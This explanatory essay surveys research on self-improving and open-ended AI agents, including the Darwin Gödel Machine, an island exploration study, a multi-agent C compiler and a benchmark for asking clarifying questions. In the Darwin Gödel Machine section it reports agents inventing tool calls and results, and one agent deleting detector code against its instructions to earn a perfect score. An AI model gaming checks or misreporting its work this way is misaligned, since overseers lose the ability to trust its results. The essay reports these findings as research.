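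In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used the company's Gemini models to set tasks for a game-playing agent and to score videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a survival game it had not trained on before, it passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks at the start and all of them by the end. Its average score eventually exceeded that of experienced human players.

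Gemini gave the scores in both training and testing, so the agent may have partly learned what Gemini rewards. Better evidence comes from play in which people directed a version trained on tasks Gemini had set. That version got much further through the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) evaluates agents by test scores instead of a model's opinion. It starts with one coding agent that can edit its own scaffold but not its language model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its test results, then proposes and codes an improvement to itself. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

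The system favours agents with high scores and few descendants. A simple version of this rule divides an agent's score by its number of direct descendants, so an agent that solves 50% of the tests and has five descendants gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has two gets 0.20. The division works like a visit-count bonus, steering the search towards agents that the system has tried less often.

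After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. A version that kept no archive and always modified the latest agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

Agents in this system also gamed a score. The model inside them sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues ran the system again to reduce this, and detected false calls by looking for special markers in the model's text. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. It had disabled the detector by removing the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and report that such gaming was more frequent when agents could see that code.

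In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements as well. The agents added lasting memory and ways to track their own performance, which helped when they moved from reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to grading mathematics. But people still fixed the tasks and the scoring, so the system was open-ended only in how it tried to raise its scores.

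### Thirteen agents on an island

An agent can also be its own judge. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 separate Claude Opus 4.7 agents on simulated islands for 30 hours each, with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and no task. A file described each agent as curious and easily bored, so some of their exploring followed an instruction. The islands reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes.

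The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented sports and ran experiments. One drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier drawings to avoid repeats. This activity was far more varied than that of most agents without a task, perhaps because the model was newer and the island offered more to do.

The agents also learned from this time. Cloos and colleagues gave them four specific goals afterwards and compared them with 13 agents that had no notes. One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island had enough cubes for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produced more cubes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the agents without notes. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the others,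 but they had no advantage in building the tallest tower.

Some agents recorded false beliefs and kept acting on them. One wrote that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. When the researchers deleted this note, its towers became significantly taller. Another never learned to jump onto platforms and never stood on one. These agents received no outside feedback when a note was wrong.

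### Tests that point to the next problem

In early 2026, 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set up the project at Anthropic. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

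Carlini specified the product and some of its design but left most of the individual steps to the agents, none of which managed the others. Each agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem and wrote a file claiming it so that the others would choose something else. Ou's strategist also had to find the next thing to do, and it ended up adjusting logs. Carlini's agents had failing tests to work on, so the next obvious problem was a useful one to solve.

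Carlini writes that the tests must be nearly perfect, because Claude will otherwise solve the wrong problem. He spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, including the tests. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

The tests also had to divide the work. Building Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of Linux's files and leaving a random selection to the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve that selection, so different agents could work on different bugs.

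The finished compiler works on many real programs, but the code it generates is slower than GCC's with all optimisations turned off, even though Carlini had assigned an agent to make that code faster. It also calls GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, which Carlini describes as cheating. By the end, fixes and new features often broke existing features, and he could not remove several of the remaining limitations.

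### Asking the user

Tests can't help much if the agent doesn't know what the user wants. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Ambig-SWE*. They had GPT-4o remove details from 500 reports of real software problems, then let coding agents question another model that played the user and had the full reports.

The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. When the researchers required them to ask, the answers helped them solve up to 74% more problems than they had with the shortened reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

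In a second experiment, agents received either a full or a shortened report and could ask questions. The table shows how often they asked when the prompt merely allowed questions and when it said that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Allowed: details missing | Allowed: full report | Critical: details missing | Critical: full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
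| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at asking at the right time without also asking more unnecessary questions. Under the stronger prompt, Llama asked nearly every time, whether or not any information was missing. Encouraging models to ask questions is evidently not enough to make most of them recognize when information is missing.

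The quality of an agent's questions also depends on what it does before asking. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked roughly four questions per problem about things they could not find there. When required to ask questions, Qwen asked six, including some it could have answered by reading the code. Real users may be less patient than the simulated one, so the number of questions matters.

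More recent results suggest that agents are still weak at asking questions. In 2026 tests by Huang and colleagues, agents seldom asked, although replies would have helped. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of information most affect success on software tasks and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

### Who decides that the work is finished?

*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes adding a second loop around the agent so that the model no longer decides when to stop. After the model reports that it is done, the scaffold can send another message, start a new session or pass the work to another agent. Gricha's 200 passes and Carlini's compiler project both used loops like this. Carlini's loop had no built-in end, though one agent accidentally stopped its own loop by shutting down the wrong program.

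Ronacher, a programmer who has used such loops, says they work very well for translating code between languages, speeding up programs, looking for security flaws and doing research. He has had little success with code that people must maintain for years. Models tend to respond to each fault by adding a small local defence, and a loop repeats this until the program looks sturdier but nobody understands it.

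Carlini stresses how accurately a test measures success, while Ronacher thinks it matters more whether the output has to last or is a straightforward translation of something that already exists. The compiler offers some support for both views. Good tests made it work, but Carlini rates its code as reasonable, though far below an expert's. Ronacher's evidence is personal experience, so it can't show how common the problem is.

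Limits can prevent some of this growth. Permission to make no changes greatly reduced needless edits in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. Ou's guideline to spend 80% of effort on existing work seems to have kept an agent on one subject. An owner can also cap the number of rounds, as Wang and colleagues did in Voyager, or how long each program can run. A technical barrier is safer than an instruction for anything the agent must not touch. The agent that removed the markers had been told to leave them alone, but it could still edit the code that recorded them.

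### The cost in discovery

Any of these methods can also rule out a valuable surprise. A model judge is likely to favour things that resemble what people already admire. When Gangloff let the judge read the proofs as well, it beat the formula only at picking out theorems from curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the judge's knowledge of which results people teach and celebrate. That knowledge doesn't cover truly new ideas, so the judge loses its advantage on the ideas an explorer most needs it to assess.

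Tests narrow the search in a different way. Carlini's agents had a clear target partly because good compilers already exist, and the compiler they produced was slower than those. Agents working toward a test can still find unexpected methods if the system keeps more than the current best result. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so the system would never have produced that agent if it had dropped every line of work after a decline. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

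Strict stopping rules have the same drawback, because some ideas take a long time to produce results. Voyager reduced this problem by leaving abandoned tasks available for later, when the agent might have better tools. Asking the user questions probably has a smaller drawback, especially if the agent explores first, but the answers can only include what the user has already thought of.

Agents given freedom on the island found a useful technique that Cloos and colleagues could not have specified, because they had built the simulator without knowing it was possible. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in the middle of a jump. This later helped when the researchers asked agents to throw a block onto the highest point without climbing. More than half of the newcomers failed to do this within the hour, compared with three of the 13 experienced agents. Deleting the technique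 from one agent's notes raised its time from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

An owner could therefore let an agent explore in a sandbox first, then give it specific work with good tests and a clear end. The tests might also catch false beliefs from the first stage. But the newcomers had no practice, so the experiment doesn't show that free exploration beats assigned practice. To test that, Cloos and colleagues would need a third group that spends the same 30 hours on assigned tasks and then attempts goals that neither group has practised.
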